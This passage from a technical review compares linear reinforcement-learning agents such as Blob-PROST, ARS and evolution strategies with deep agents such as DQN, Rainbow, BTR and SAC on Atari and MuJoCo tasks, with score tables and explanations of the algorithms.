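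They also reported that the *best* of the 24 runs beat DQN on 32 of the 49 games, as a sign of what the linear agent could reach. That is well below the roughly 47 games expected if the two agents were equally good, because the best of 24 runs would then beat a single run of the other agent 24 times out of 25. DQN's score came from its best moment in training, which explains some of the shortfall, but hardly all of it. DQN's headline achievement was reaching at least 75% of the human tester's score on 29 games. The linear agent's middle run did this on 20 games and its best run on 34.

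The figure of 41% also hides how differently the two agents did from game to game. On 17 games, none of the 24 linear runs beat DQN. On at least six others, including Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, all 24 did. These were some of the largest gaps, with human-normalised scores in brackets:

| Game | Linear agent | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Star Gunner | 1,228 (6%) | 57,997 (598%) |
| Breakout | 47 (150%) | 401 (1,327%) |
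| Atlantis | 19,347 (40%) | 85,641 (450%) |
| Frostbite | 3,390 (78%) | 328 (6%) |
| Gravitar | 1,232 (42%) | 307 (5%) |
| Krull | 8,334 (845%) | 3,805 (277%) |

Liang and colleagues offer several conjectures to explain the results. DQN did well in shooting games, perhaps because a network can easily represent velocities and predict where a target will be. It also did well in games where the whole screen matters, such as Breakout. Blob-PROST compares two blobs at a time, and no pair can represent the state of a whole wall of bricks.

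Some of the linear agent's wins came in games where it is easy to die. DQN treated each lost life as the end of the game during training and the linear agent did not, which might explain these wins. Other wins came in games with very rare rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the linear agent averaged 778 points and DQN scored zero. Rare rewards give a network little to learn from if it has to learn its features from the reward. DQN's random sampling of old experience may also seldom pick the few important experiences.

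The linear agent also outscored DQN at Tennis, by 0 to −2.5, but probably because it had learned not to play. Bellemare and colleagues had already noticed that an agent can avoid losing points at Tennis by never serving, and all 24 linear runs averaged 0.0.

### Speed and memory

The linear agent took far less time to train than DQN on an ordinary processor. Liang and colleagues ran both programs for 24 hours on the same kind of desktop chip, a 3.2 GHz Intel Core i7, and then measured their speed and memory use. The last column gives the time each program would need for 200 million frames at its measured speed.

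| | Frames per second | Memory | Time for 200 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear agent, slowest game (Alien) | 280 | – | 8.3 days |
| Linear agent, fastest game (Star Gunner) | 1,500 | 3.7 GB | 1.5 days |
| DQN, same processor | 20 | 9.8 GB | 116 days |
| DQN, graphics chip | 330 | – | 7 days |

The linear agent's memory use ranged from 50 MB in Pong to 9 GB in Battle Zone, the game with the most blobs. Star Gunner came second, and most games needed less than 4 GB.

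A graphics chip removed most of DQN's disadvantage in speed. With one, DQN ran at 330 frames a second, according to later DeepMind work cited by Liang and colleagues. That was faster than the linear agent on Alien, but still slower on most games. A proper comparison remained impractical, because matching the linear agent's 24 runs on each of 49 games would have taken 1,176 DQN runs, or more than 22 years on one graphics chip.

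### Sixty games under the same rules

Machado and colleagues later ran both agents themselves on 60 games. Their team included three people who had worked on Blob-PROST and two who had worked on the 2015 DQN article, so each method had people on the team with an interest in its doing well. Both agents now had all 18 joystick actions, neither received a signal when it lost a life, and sticky actions stopped them from relying on memorised sequences of moves. The score was the average of the last 100 games of training, so higher scores earlier in training did not count. The linear agent again had 24 runs. DQN had five, which is better than one but still few for an agent whose scores vary so much.

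The researchers concluded that each agent was better on an equal number of games. A count from their score tables agrees, and it shows that DQN's slow start in Space Invaders was typical:

| Frames of training | Games with linear agent ahead | Games with DQN ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 48 | 12 |
| 50 million | 33 | 27 |
| 200 million | 29 | 30 |

(The linear agent's final score for Journey Escape is missing.) At 10 million frames, DQN led on a fifth of the games, though Machado and colleagues report less than 20%. They attribute DQN's slow start partly to having to learn features, which the linear agent has from the first frame. DQN did most of its catching up before 50 million frames.

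The wins were split evenly, but the scores in some games were far apart. In Elevator Action the linear agent finished with 11,148 points and DQN with 6, while in Star Gunner DQN won by 39,270 to 1,108. The linear agent's wins also include Tennis and Pitfall!, where it finished with about zero and DQN with less than −20. Machado and colleagues remark that in these games random exploration is more likely to lose points than to win them, so simple agents learn to stay put. Without these two games, the linear agent wins 27 and DQN wins 30.

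The linear agent generally improved more steadily than DQN, reaching its best score at the final checkpoint in 50 of the 60 games, compared with 35 for DQN. But its scores could also drop sharply. In Centipede, its average rose to 15,600 points at 100 million frames, then fell to 1,189 by 200 million. DQN therefore counts as the winner with 2,839 points, even though it was far behind for most of training.

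Some of DQN's most impressive early results shrank. Its Breakout score fell from 401 in 2015 to 35, and its lead over the linear agent in Space Invaders fell from 1,253 points to 64. Breakout was one of only three games on which Machado and colleagues saw both agents do worse than in earlier published results, so the new rules do not explain every change. DeepMind had reported the best moment of a single run, which probably explains part of the rest.

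The re-run is evidence against the earlier conjecture that DQN lost at Frostbite and Gravitar because its training games ended with each lost life. Without that rule, DQN scored 280 at Frostbite and 155 at Gravitar, slightly worse than before, and the linear agent kept its large leads. The results fit the conjecture about shooting games better, since DQN again won easily at Star Gunner, Demon Attack and Beam Rider. But the linear agent won at Defender and Phoenix, which are also shooting games, so the type of game is at best a rough guide to which agent will win.

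### Designing features with hindsight

An obvious objection is that people designed the Blob-PROST features for Atari after studying what made DQN succeed. If a human has to work out which features matter, the linear agent's score is weak evidence of what simple learning can do on its own.

The results count against one version of the objection, that the designers tailored their features to a few familiar games. They developed the features and chose the settings on nine games, but the middle linear run beat DQN on only 2 of those 9, compared with 19 of the other 40. The designers may still have gained an advantage from knowing Atari in general.

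Mnih and colleagues had raised a different version of this complaint in 2013, against the older feature sets. Those sets removed the background from the screen and treated each of the 128 colours separately. Atari games often give each type of object its own colour, so a list of where each colour appears is close to a list of where each type of object is. DQN's input was greyscale, and it had to learn to detect objects. Only the part of the complaint about colour applies to Blob-PROST. It doesn't need to remove the background, which usually reduces to a handful of blobs, but it depends on colour even more than Basic did.

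Defenders of Blob-PROST reply that DQN's designers built in knowledge too, although Plaat and many others describe DQN as learning joystick actions from raw pixels without hand-crafted features. The designers chose to crop the image to the playing area, apply the same filters across the whole screen, make those filters about the size of an Atari object, and supply four screens so that movement would be visible. Liang and colleagues argue that these choices may matter more to DQN's scores than the particular features it learned in each game.

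This reply is partly convincing. The fixed features achieved similar results on about half the games, so learned features cannot have been necessary for DQN-level scores there. But this does not show that DQN's own scores came from the same few choices. The two agents also differed in their learning rule, use of colour and use of stored experience, and any of these could have helped one and hurt the other. A more direct test would be to keep DQN's network, fix its filters at random values and measure how far its scores fall.

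The knowledge built into convolution also applies more widely than the knowledge built into Blob-PROST. Convolution was used for image recognition before Atari, and it works on photographs. Blob-PROST works because Atari's designers drew most things as flat patches of a single colour. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that objects in natural images, like many in Atari, consist of several separate blobs, and a shaded object in a modern game could break into hundreds.

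The history also weakens the case for linear methods. Yavar Naddaf introduced BASS, DISCO and the RAM features in a 2010 thesis, and several more linear agents followed, but none combined relative positions, movement and blobs in this way until DQN had shown what was possible. Machado himself calls fixed features an intermediate step and considers the ability to learn representations essential for intelligent agents. But he recommends fixed features to researchers studying some other part of an Atari agent, because a good set makes it easier to tell what the new part contributes.

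## Have linear agents kept up with deep agents on Atari since DQN?

No published linear agent has kept up with deep agents on Atari. The strongest recent deep agent trained on DQN's budget of 200 million frames has a typical human-normalised score almost ten times DQN's. The latest full set of linear scores comes from the 60-game re-run, whose journal version came out in 2018. A search of arXiv found no later linear agent tested on the full ALE suite. Any comparison is therefore between current deep agents and the linear agent that Liang and colleagues designed in 2015. It can show how far that agent has fallen behind, but not how well a linear agent could do after another decade of work.

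### Deep agents from Rainbow to 2026

Rainbow (2018) added six improvements to DQN that other researchers had tested separately. For example, it replays surprising experiences more often, learns from the rewards of three steps at once, and predicts the range of possible returns instead of only their average. Its median human-normalised score was 231% after 200 million frames.

The next large gain came from planning. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a model of the game that predicts rewards, values and good moves several steps ahead. It searches through 50 simulated continuations before each decision. MuZero trained on 20 billion frames per game, more than ten years of continuous play, and its median score was 2,041%. A second version repeatedly re-ran the search on earlier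 play to get better training targets, and reached a median of 731% with only 200 million frames per game.

MuZero fell short of the human tester on six of the 57 games. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to beat the tester on all 57. The agent trains 32 policies that differ in how far ahead they look and how large a bonus they receive for reaching unfamiliar situations. A simple controller learns which policies to use in each game.

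Agent57 needed about 90 billion frames. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced MEME, a successor that needs far fewer. On Asterix, Agent57 scored 2,778 points after 1 billion frames and 763,477 after 90 billion, while MEME scored 861,781 after 200 million. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster", 2023) needed much less experience still. With a larger network and many more updates per decision, it reached roughly human-level scores on 26 games after 100,000 decisions, or about two hours of play. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) reported a new best result with that amount of play for agents that learn a model of the game from small pieces of the screen.

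*Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) presents BTR, which adds six more improvements to Rainbow and trains on 200 million frames in under 12 hours on a desktop PC. Its interquartile mean (IQM), the average after dropping the top and bottom quarters of the scores, was 736%. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) reports an IQM of 498% for RL-D², an agent that chooses actions with a diffusion model, a type of network better known for generating images.

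| Agent | Frames per game | Games | Result, human = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 200 million | 57 | median 231% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 57 | median 2,041% |
| MuZero, low-data version | 200 million | 57 | median 731% |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 57 | above 100% on every game |
| BBF | 0.4 million | 26 | about human level |
| BTR | 200 million | 60 | median 469%, IQM 736% |
| RL-D² | – | 56 | median 409%, IQM 498% |

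Test conditions differ, so the rows are not a strict ranking. DQN has an IQM of 77% in Clark and colleagues' table and 189% in the RL-D² study. Rainbow's median of 231% falls to 151% in Clark and colleagues' table.

Human world records are a harder target than the tester's scores. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put the median record at about 4,400% on the usual scale. The agent in *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) beat 24 records after 1 billion frames, compared with 18 for Agent57 and 16 for MEME. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), no agent averages 80% of the record scores. In *AtariBench* (2026), deep agents trained on a single game ranked first on 14 of 16 games in 30-second tests against general-purpose models that handle both images and text.

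### The linear agent beside them

The table below compares the linear agent's scores after 200 million frames with the scores that Clark and colleagues list. Bellemare and colleagues used the first five games for development, and the linear agent beat BTR on the last two. The linear agent's percentages are calculated from the re-run's scores on 59 games, using Clark and colleagues' reference scores for random and human play.

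| | Linear agent | DQN | Rainbow | BTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 4,358 | 2,803 | 16,547 | 608,829 |
| Beam Rider | 2,234 | 5,203 | 6,084 | 110,415 |
| Freeway | 32 | 26 | 33 | 34 |
| Seaquest | 1,403 | 2,416 | 9,590 | 428,263 |
| Space Invaders | 760 | 1,797 | 4,455 | 54,262 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 574 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Venture | 139 | 13 | 1,537 | 1 |
| Median, human = 100% | 59% | 73% | 151% | 469% |
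| IQM, human = 100% | 66% | 77% | 185% | 736% |

The linear agent is close to DQN, well behind Rainbow and far behind BTR. BTR scored higher on 55 of the 59 games. The linear agent scored higher on Montezuma's Revenge, Venture and, by about one point, Bowling. On Pitfall!, both scored zero.

The test conditions favoured BTR in several ways. The linear agent's score comes from the end of training, while the other three columns give the best score at any point. The linear agent's games stopped after five minutes and BTR's after 30. The linear agent chose an action every five frames and BTR every four. The linear agent's scores are averaged over 24 runs and BTR's over four. Both agents played with sticky actions, and neither received a signal when it lost a life.

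These differences are too small to explain the gap. If points come at a steady rate, games that are six times longer can raise a score at most sixfold. A sixth of BTR's score would still be about 12 times the linear agent's on Space Invaders and 51 times on Seaquest, although the two would be almost level on Q\*bert.

Two studies with rules closer to the re-run's provide a check. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) used sticky actions, all 18 joystick actions and scores from the end of training. At Alien, the linear agent scored 4,273 points, more than the 2,805 of Double DQN, an early improvement on DQN, and almost as many as the 4,315 of the study's new agent. At Amidar, the linear agent scored 411, behind Double DQN's 509 and the new agent's 922. So the linear agent can still compete with close relatives of DQN on some games. According to the study, most work with sticky actions gives agents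 only the joystick actions that matter in each game, which should make learning easier.

In the other study, *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) tested an agent called Wayfarer. They chose ten games in which rewards are rare or arrive long after the actions that earned them. Wayfarer learns which situations are far apart in time, trains skills for getting from one to another, and can then choose a whole skill as if it were one action. In Private Eye, reaching an important item takes about 600 correct decisions in a row. After 6% of training, Wayfarer had learned a single skill that reached it.

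Wayfarer's median score was 69% of human level after 200 million frames, and it performed about as well overall as DreamerV3, a deep agent that trains inside a learned model of the game. The linear agent's median was 11% on the nine of these games for which it has a score. It scored zero at Pitfall!, but no agent in the study scored higher.

The linear agent also no longer leads early in training. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports scores after 10 million frames, the point at which the linear agent led DQN on 48 of 60 games. On the first nine games in alphabetical order, from Alien to Beam Rider, the linear agent beats that study's DQN on six and its PPO on all nine. But it beats Rainbow on only two and the study's new agent, ULD, on one. It beats DreamerV3 on none of the eight games where both have scores, although at Asteroids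 it loses by only 1,350 to 1,359.

### A separate step size for each feature

Research on linear learning has continued, but mostly on the learning rule. The Blob-PROST agent's rule had an obvious weakness, because it used one step size for all features. To keep learning stable, the agent set that step size to 0.5 divided by the largest number of features that had been active at once. In Battle Zone, where one screen can activate about 255,000 features, the step size could fall to 0.000002 and never rise again. The agent would then learn as slowly about a feature that marks an approaching shell as about one that marks a patch of sky.

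Javed, Sharifnassab and Sutton (2024) addressed this problem in *SwiftTD*. Their algorithm gives each feature i its own step size αᵢ, written as exp(βᵢ) so that it always stays positive. After each step, it adjusts β as well as the weights:

βᵢ ← βᵢ + (θ ÷ αᵢ) δ pᵢ

Here δ is the temporal-difference error, θ sets how fast the step sizes change, and pᵢ is a fading record of how a larger step size for this feature would have changed recent predictions. The step size grows if a larger one would have moved those predictions in the direction that reduces the current error, and shrinks if it would have moved them the other way.

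Large step sizes can make a prediction overshoot, so SwiftTD also limits the total update. With φᵢ for the value of feature i, it computes

E = Σ αᵢφᵢ²

which is the fraction of the error that one update would remove. Suppose the prediction is 0 and the right answer is 20. An E of 0.5 moves the prediction to 10, while an E of 3 moves it to 60 and makes the error worse. Whenever E exceeds a limit η, usually 0.5, the algorithm multiplies every step size in that update by η ÷ E. It also makes a lasting cut to the step sizes of the active features.

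For example, if three active features have step sizes of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, then E is 1 and the update uses 0.45, 0.025 and 0.025. The first feature still receives 90% of the correction. In the Blob-PROST agent, all three would receive equal shares.

Javed and colleagues tested SwiftTD on predicting rewards in Atari games. For 216,000 steps, or two hours at 30 steps a second, a trained Rainbow agent played while the linear learner learned to predict the discounted future reward. Its inputs were the last action and reward, plus 112,896 features made by sorting 84 × 84 pixels into 16 levels of brightness. SwiftTD matched or beat an older linear method, True Online TD(λ), on every game, and in some games its error was about a tenth as large. In Pong, it assigned the most credit to pixels along the path of the ball. Without the limit on E, learning diverged on Frostbite and H.E.R.O. at every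 setting the researchers tried.

This is good evidence that the learning rule had been limiting linear predictors, but weak evidence about how well linear agents can play, because the learner never chose an action. It didn't have to explore, and Rainbow had already found the situations worth learning about. The comparison was also with another linear method, not a deep one.

*Swift-Sarsa* (Javed and Sutton, 2025) extended the method to choosing actions. The agent keeps separate weights and step sizes for each action and learns from the usual Sarsa error. In the test, it received up to 60,000 inputs, of which only two mattered. One of the two switched on every 50 to 70 steps, and if the agent then chose the matching action out of four, it received a reward four to six steps later. All other inputs switched on and off at random. Over 300,000 steps, Swift-Sarsa came close to the best possible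 average reward for a wide range of settings, although it did worse with 60,000 inputs than with 30,000.

The test shows that a linear agent can find two useful signals among tens of thousands and connect them to a delayed reward. An agent using Blob-PROST faces a similar problem, since most of the 114.7 million features are useless in any one game. But Javed and Sutton designed the test so that a linear policy is optimal and random actions earn rewards fairly often, and neither is guaranteed in Atari games. They suggest that Swift-Sarsa with better features might perform similarly to deep agents on Atari, but they did not try it. The obvious experiment is to run Swift-Sarsa with Blob-PROST features under the rules of the 60-game re-run.

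### Classical learning rules inside a network

If DQN's success came from its network, a network trained with a classical rule should do about as well. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017) tested this in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a network somewhat smaller than DQN's with Sarsa(λ) and eligibility traces, without a replay buffer or target network. To avoid choosing favourable games, they used the 12 games from DQN's list whose names begin with A or B.

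They concluded that their agent outperformed DQN, but the result depends on which score one uses. Its median score was 125% of DQN's at the best point in training but 78% at the end, and the number of games it won fell from 8 of 12 to 5. The mean was 218% even at the end, mainly because of huge scores at Asterix and Asteroids.

Two other differences make the result less impressive. Each agent trained for 200,000 games, which exceeds DQN's 200 million frames if the games average more than 17 seconds. DQN also made a completely random move 5% of the time, even during testing, while the Sarsa agent mostly avoided moves it had rated poorly. When Elfwing and colleagues made their best Asterix agent move at random 5% of the time, its score fell from 104,299 to 7,152, close to DQN's 6,012. The same change reduced the Asteroids agent's score from 15,833 to 1,521, slightly below DQN's 1,629. Much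 of these agents' lead evidently came from how they chose actions, although they had not trained with such random moves.

The network and the linear Blob-PROST agent both used Sarsa(λ), so their scores on the same 12 games allow a rough comparison of learned and fixed features. At the end of training, the network scored higher on seven games and the linear agent on five. Both studies stopped games after five minutes, but the network had only two runs per game, did not face sticky actions and probably had more experience. With a small network and a classical learning rule, learned features had no consistent advantage over Blob-PROST.

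Streaming agents take the idea further by learning from each step once, as it happens, and then discarding it. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) compares DQN with two of them. StreamQ combines Q-learning with eligibility traces, and QRC adds a correction term to make learning more stable. The study also gave QRC an extra task, predicting its own later features, to help the network learn useful ones. Here are human-normalised scores on six of the 26 games after 40 million frames, with the linear agent's at its nearest checkpoint, 50 million:

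| Game | DQN | StreamQ | QRC | QRC with extra task | Linear agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 8% | 6% | −1% | 13% | 44% |
| Amidar | 9% | 14% | 3% | 17% | 19% |
| Assault | 78% | 148% | 21% | 313% | 83% |
| Freeway | 0% | 40% | 56% | 102% | 110% |
| James Bond | 37% | 56% | 45% | 143% | 209% |
| Kangaroo | 215% | 57% | 36% | 406% | 80% |

StreamQ beat DQN on four of these six games, so a deep agent does not need a replay buffer to match DQN. QRC improved on all six with the extra task, which suggests that its main difficulty was learning good features. The linear agent, which starts with good features, beat StreamQ on five games and the improved QRC on four. However, it used 25% more frames, and some of the margins were narrow.

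Better networks account for much of the progress since DQN. Clark and colleagues removed BTR's improvements one at a time on five games, and performance fell most when they went back to a small network. The larger network raised the IQM by 142%. Rainbow with a larger network reached 630% on those games, compared with 774% for BTR and 358% for the better of two published versions of ordinary Rainbow.

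The learning rule also matters. Schrittwieser and colleagues removed MuZero's search and replaced its training targets with those of Q-learning. The altered agent learned more slowly on Ms. Pac-Man and finished with a much lower score.

Several of the other additions do not require a network. A linear agent could also learn from several steps of reward at once, replay its most surprising experiences or receive a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Deep agents have had years of such improvements, while the linear agent in these comparisons still uses a learning rule and features from 2015. Some of the gap between 66% and 736% may therefore come from techniques that nobody has tried with Blob-PROST on the full suite.

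## When do linear policies match deep agents on control tasks and Atari?

A linear agent can turn its inputs directly into actions through one layer of weights, instead of learning values as the Blob-PROST agent did. A search adjusts the weights to improve the scores. Such policies have matched deep agents on many simulated control tasks and, with the console's memory as input, on a few Atari games.

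Most of the control results come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The agent drives the joints of a simulated body, such as a one-legged Hopper, a HalfCheetah or a Humanoid, and earns reward mainly for moving forward. Its inputs are quantities such as joint positions and velocities rather than images. A linear policy needs 102 weights for HalfCheetah, which has 17 inputs and 6 motors, and 6,392 for Humanoid, which has 376 inputs and 17 motors.

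### Augmented random search

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, looked for the simplest algorithm that could solve these tasks. The core of their answer is at least 50 years old. The policy is a grid of weights, M, and the action is M multiplied by the list of inputs. Each round of augmented random search (ARS) has four steps:

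1. Draw several random directions δ, each a grid of numbers the same size as M.
2. For each direction, play one episode with the weights M + νδ and one with M − νδ, where ν is a small number.
3. Rank the directions by the better of their two scores and keep the best b.
4. Move M along each direction that is left, in proportion to the difference between its two scores:

M ← M + (α ÷ bσ) × Σ (r₊ − r₋) δ

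Here r₊ and r₋ are the two scores, α is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the scores used in the update. Suppose a policy has two weights, both 0. It scores 30 when the direction (1, −1) is added to the weights and 10 when it is subtracted. For the direction (0.5, 2), the scores are 12 and 8. If b is 1, the agent drops the second direction. The remaining scores, 30 and 10, differ by 20 and have a standard deviation of 10. With α at 0.02, the weights move by 0.02 ÷ 10 × 20 = 0.04 times the first direction, to 0.04 and −0.04.

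Dividing by σ keeps the steps from growing too large. Once a Humanoid can walk, a small change in its weights may make it fall early, so the scores vary more. Without the division, the steps at round 300 would be about a thousand times larger than at the start. ARS also rescales every input by its running mean and standard deviation. Otherwise, changing the weight on an input that ranges from 90 to 100 would alter the action far more than making the same change for an input between −1 and 1. Mania and colleagues could not train a Humanoid without this rescaling.

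### Linear policies on the walking tasks

Linear policies had already done well on these tasks with a gradient method. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, used the natural policy gradient. An ordinary gradient step limits how far the weights move. A natural-gradient step limits how far the probabilities of actions move, so weights with a drastic effect on behaviour change less. (Their agent did estimate values, but only to judge which actions had turned out better than expected.)

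The linear policy's final score on Swimmer was almost three times the published score for a neural network trained with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO. It came within 1% of TRPO's published scores on Hopper and Humanoid, and scored 6% lower on Walker2d, 8% lower on Ant and 14% lower on HalfCheetah.

Mania and colleagues then measured how many episodes ARS needed to reach a set score, averaged over three runs:

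| Task | Target score | ARS, linear | Natural gradient, linear | TRPO, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 325 | 100 | 1,450 | never reached |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 1,973 | 13,920 | 10,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,430 | 1,707 | 11,250 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 4,390 | 24,000 | 36,840 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 3,580 | 20,800 | 39,240 | 73,500 |
| Humanoid | 6,000 | 142,600 | about 130,000 | – |

Random search reached the target score faster than the network on four of the five tasks with figures for both. But the targets suited linear policies, since all except Humanoid's were set at 90% of the final score of Rajeswaran and colleagues' linear policy. Mania and colleagues also chose the best of four versions of ARS for each task, and tuned it on the same three random seeds they used for their reported results.

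ARS compared less well with soft actor–critic (SAC), a deep agent that reuses stored experience and earns extra reward for keeping its actions varied. After equal numbers of steps, ARS scored about 10% higher than SAC on Hopper and 20% higher on Walker2d, but lower on Ant. On HalfCheetah, ARS scored 5,024 points and SAC about 11,500.

Mania and colleagues claimed that ARS needed at most a fifteenth of the computing of its fastest competitor, the evolution strategy from *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The evolution strategy was also a random search, and it trained neural networks on many machines at once. It took 10 minutes on 1,440 processors, or 240 hours of processor time, to reach 6,000 points on Humanoid. ARS took a median of 21 minutes on 48 processors, or about 16 hours of processor time.

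The saving over gradient-based agents varies much more. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023), Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues timed a million steps of HalfCheetah. ARS took 5 minutes, PPO took 10, and SAC took 80 without a GPU and 30 with one.

Because each run took little compute, Mania and colleagues could repeat each experiment with 100 random seeds, while other researchers typically used three to six. ARS succeeded about 70% of the time on every task except Walker2d, where it succeeded 20% of the time. A quarter of the Humanoid runs reached 6,000 points within 13 minutes, while another quarter took more than 45 minutes. Some Humanoids learned to hop on one leg, walk backwards or move in a swirl. Mania and colleagues concluded in the conference version of their paper, *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement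 learning* (2018), that the usual way of assessing performance on these tasks is too optimistic.

In NIPS's published reviews of that version, the referees disagreed about what the result meant. One thought it pointed to problems with MuJoCo as a test bed. Another remained unconvinced because Mania and colleagues had adjusted their method to particular tasks, whereas more complex learners are appealing because they are general.

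In one adjustment, Mania and colleagues removed Humanoid's survival bonus during training and restored it for testing. The bonus gives 5 points for every step the robot stays up, so it can collect nearly 5,000 points by standing still for 1,000 steps. ARS learned to do this when the bonus was included. PPO and SAC do not need the change because their random actions keep the body moving.

### Walking without looking

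Raffin and colleagues simplified the policy further by taking away its inputs. Each joint follows a wave fixed in advance:

target position = a × sin(θ(t) + φ) + b

The size of the swing is a, its centre is b, and φ sets its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θ advances with time, at one speed for half of the cycle and another for the rest. An evolution strategy tunes these numbers, about a dozen per task. The scores below are averages over 10 runs of a million steps each:

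| Task | Waves, no inputs | ARS, linear | SAC, network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 1,241 | 4,514 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 2,195 | 10,538 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 2,538 | 4,039 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 267 | 240 |
| Walker2d | 1,508 | 444 | 3,192 |

On Swimmer, the waves scored highest, and a simpler version with only two tuned numbers, one frequency and one delay between the joints, did equally well. Removing the delay lowered the simpler version's score from 356 to −119. Evidently, a Swimmer score mainly measures whether a method finds the right rhythm. On the other four tasks, SAC scored more than twice as much as the waves, so sensing and a network helped there.

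The method still used some sensor feedback, because a simple controller compared each joint's real position with the target set by the waves and calculated the force to apply. Raffin and colleagues treat this controller as part of the environment, but agents on the standard tasks have to choose the forces themselves.

Raffin and colleagues also tried both methods on a real four-legged robot the size of a cat. SAC's policy ran at 0.81 metres a second in simulation but only 0.04 on the robot, because it produced jerky commands. The waves reached 0.55 in simulation and 0.36 on the robot. Randomising the simulation during training is a common way to prepare a policy for real hardware, but the researchers deliberately trained SAC without it, so these results don't show the best SAC can do.

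### Three evolution strategies against DQN, PPO and SAC

Wong, de Nobel and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison in a Leiden University study, *Solving Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks with Evolution Strategies and Linear Policy Networks* (another version is titled *Solving Deep Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Linear Policy Networks*). They ran every method five times on each task. They trained the gradient-based agents both with the usual network and with its hidden layers removed, which made the agent linear.

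An evolution strategy generates a cloud of candidate policies around a central one, plays them all, ranks them and moves the centre towards the best. It uses only the ranking, whereas ARS uses the sizes of the score differences. The three strategies in the study differ in how the cloud changes shape. CSA-ES, the simplest, adjusts only the cloud's overall size, and it was usually good enough. Another, sep-CMA-ES, can also stretch the cloud along individual weights. CMA-ES learns which weights should change together, which requires a number for every pair of weights. Humanoid would need about 41 million of these numbers, which is presumably why the study has no CMA-ES score for that task.

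These are the best scores each agent reached within the same number of steps, averaged over the five runs:

| Task | Weights in linear policy | CSA-ES, linear | PPO, linear | PPO, network | SAC, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 8 | 500 | 197 | 500 | – |
| Lunar Lander | 32 | 268 | −37 | 145 | – |
| Swimmer | 16 | 281 | 33 | 62 | 50 |
| HalfCheetah | 102 | 4,873 | 2,254 | 2,566 | 14,662 |
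| Hopper | 33 | 2,594 | 910 | 2,938 | 3,620 |
| Walker2d | 102 | 1,924 | 490 | 4,003 | 3,790 |
| Ant | 216 | 2,647 | 4,467 | 2,904 | 6,372 |
| Humanoid | 6,392 | 821 | 3,561 | 2,490 | 7,282 |

Evolution did best on the easier tasks. It solved CartPole after 2,000 to 3,000 steps, while DQN needed 20,000. This was mostly luck, since some of the first random policies could already balance the pole. A deep agent had the highest score on each of the last five tasks. With more steps, several evolution runs, though not all, found linear Humanoid policies that scored about 8,000 points, more than SAC's best. But the fastest evolution run to reach 6,000 points took 50 million steps, compared with 1 million for SAC.

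The large win on Swimmer probably owes much to the discount factor. The study used 0.99 for PPO and SAC, which makes a reward 500 steps away count for less than 1% of an immediate one. When Raffin and colleagues raised it to 0.9999 on Swimmer, PPO scored 334 and SAC 240, although with twice as many training steps. Evolution strategies don't have this problem because they use the total score of the episode.

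As in the ARS experiments, Wong and colleagues removed the survival bonus from the walking tasks, but only for evolution. This fixed a weakness of evolution, but someone first had to notice that the bodies were standing still. Training the deep agents with and without the bonus would show how much the change matters.

Wong and colleagues also concluded that gradient methods generally fail to find good linear policies, but the failures are evidence only against particular algorithms at particular settings. Linear PPO scored 910 on Hopper and 490 on Walker2d, whereas Rajeswaran and colleagues had reached 3,651 and 5,234 by training linear policies with a natural gradient method, though on an older version of the tasks and with far more training on Walker2d. Even in the Leiden study, linear PPO beat the PPO network on Ant and Humanoid.

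Linear DQN scored 17 on CartPole because it cannot represent the true values. Without hidden layers, it estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of the raw readings. The true value is highest when the pole is upright and falls off on both sides, but the higher of two weighted sums can only have a valley in the middle, never a peak. A linear *policy* only needs to push towards the side where the pole is leaning. Srikanth (2022), in *Linear Function Approximation as a Computationally Efficient Method*, trained such a policy by natural gradient and reported better CartPole scores than PPO's, after replacing the four readings with seven features that included sines and cosines.

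### Nine Atari games from memory

For Atari, the linear policies read the console's 128 bytes of memory, which hold quantities such as positions directly, and not the screen. Suppose one byte holds the height of the ball in Pong and another the height of the paddle. A positive weight on the first and a negative weight on the second are enough to move the paddle towards the ball. Space Invaders has six actions, so its policy has 128 × 6 = 768 weights, compared with about 1.5 million in DQN. The table gives the highest average among the three evolution strategies and the 2015 DQN scores that the study used for comparison:

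| Game | Linear policy, from memory | DQN, from the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 88,580 | 85,641 |
| Beam Rider | 2,222 | 6,846 |
| Boxing | 96.8 | 71.8 |
| Crazy Climber | 36,170 | 114,103 |
| Enduro | 69 | 302 |
| Pong | 7.4 | 18.9 |
| Q\*bert | 7,385 | 10,596 |
| Seaquest | 959 | 5,286 |
| Space Invaders | 1,972 | 1,976 |

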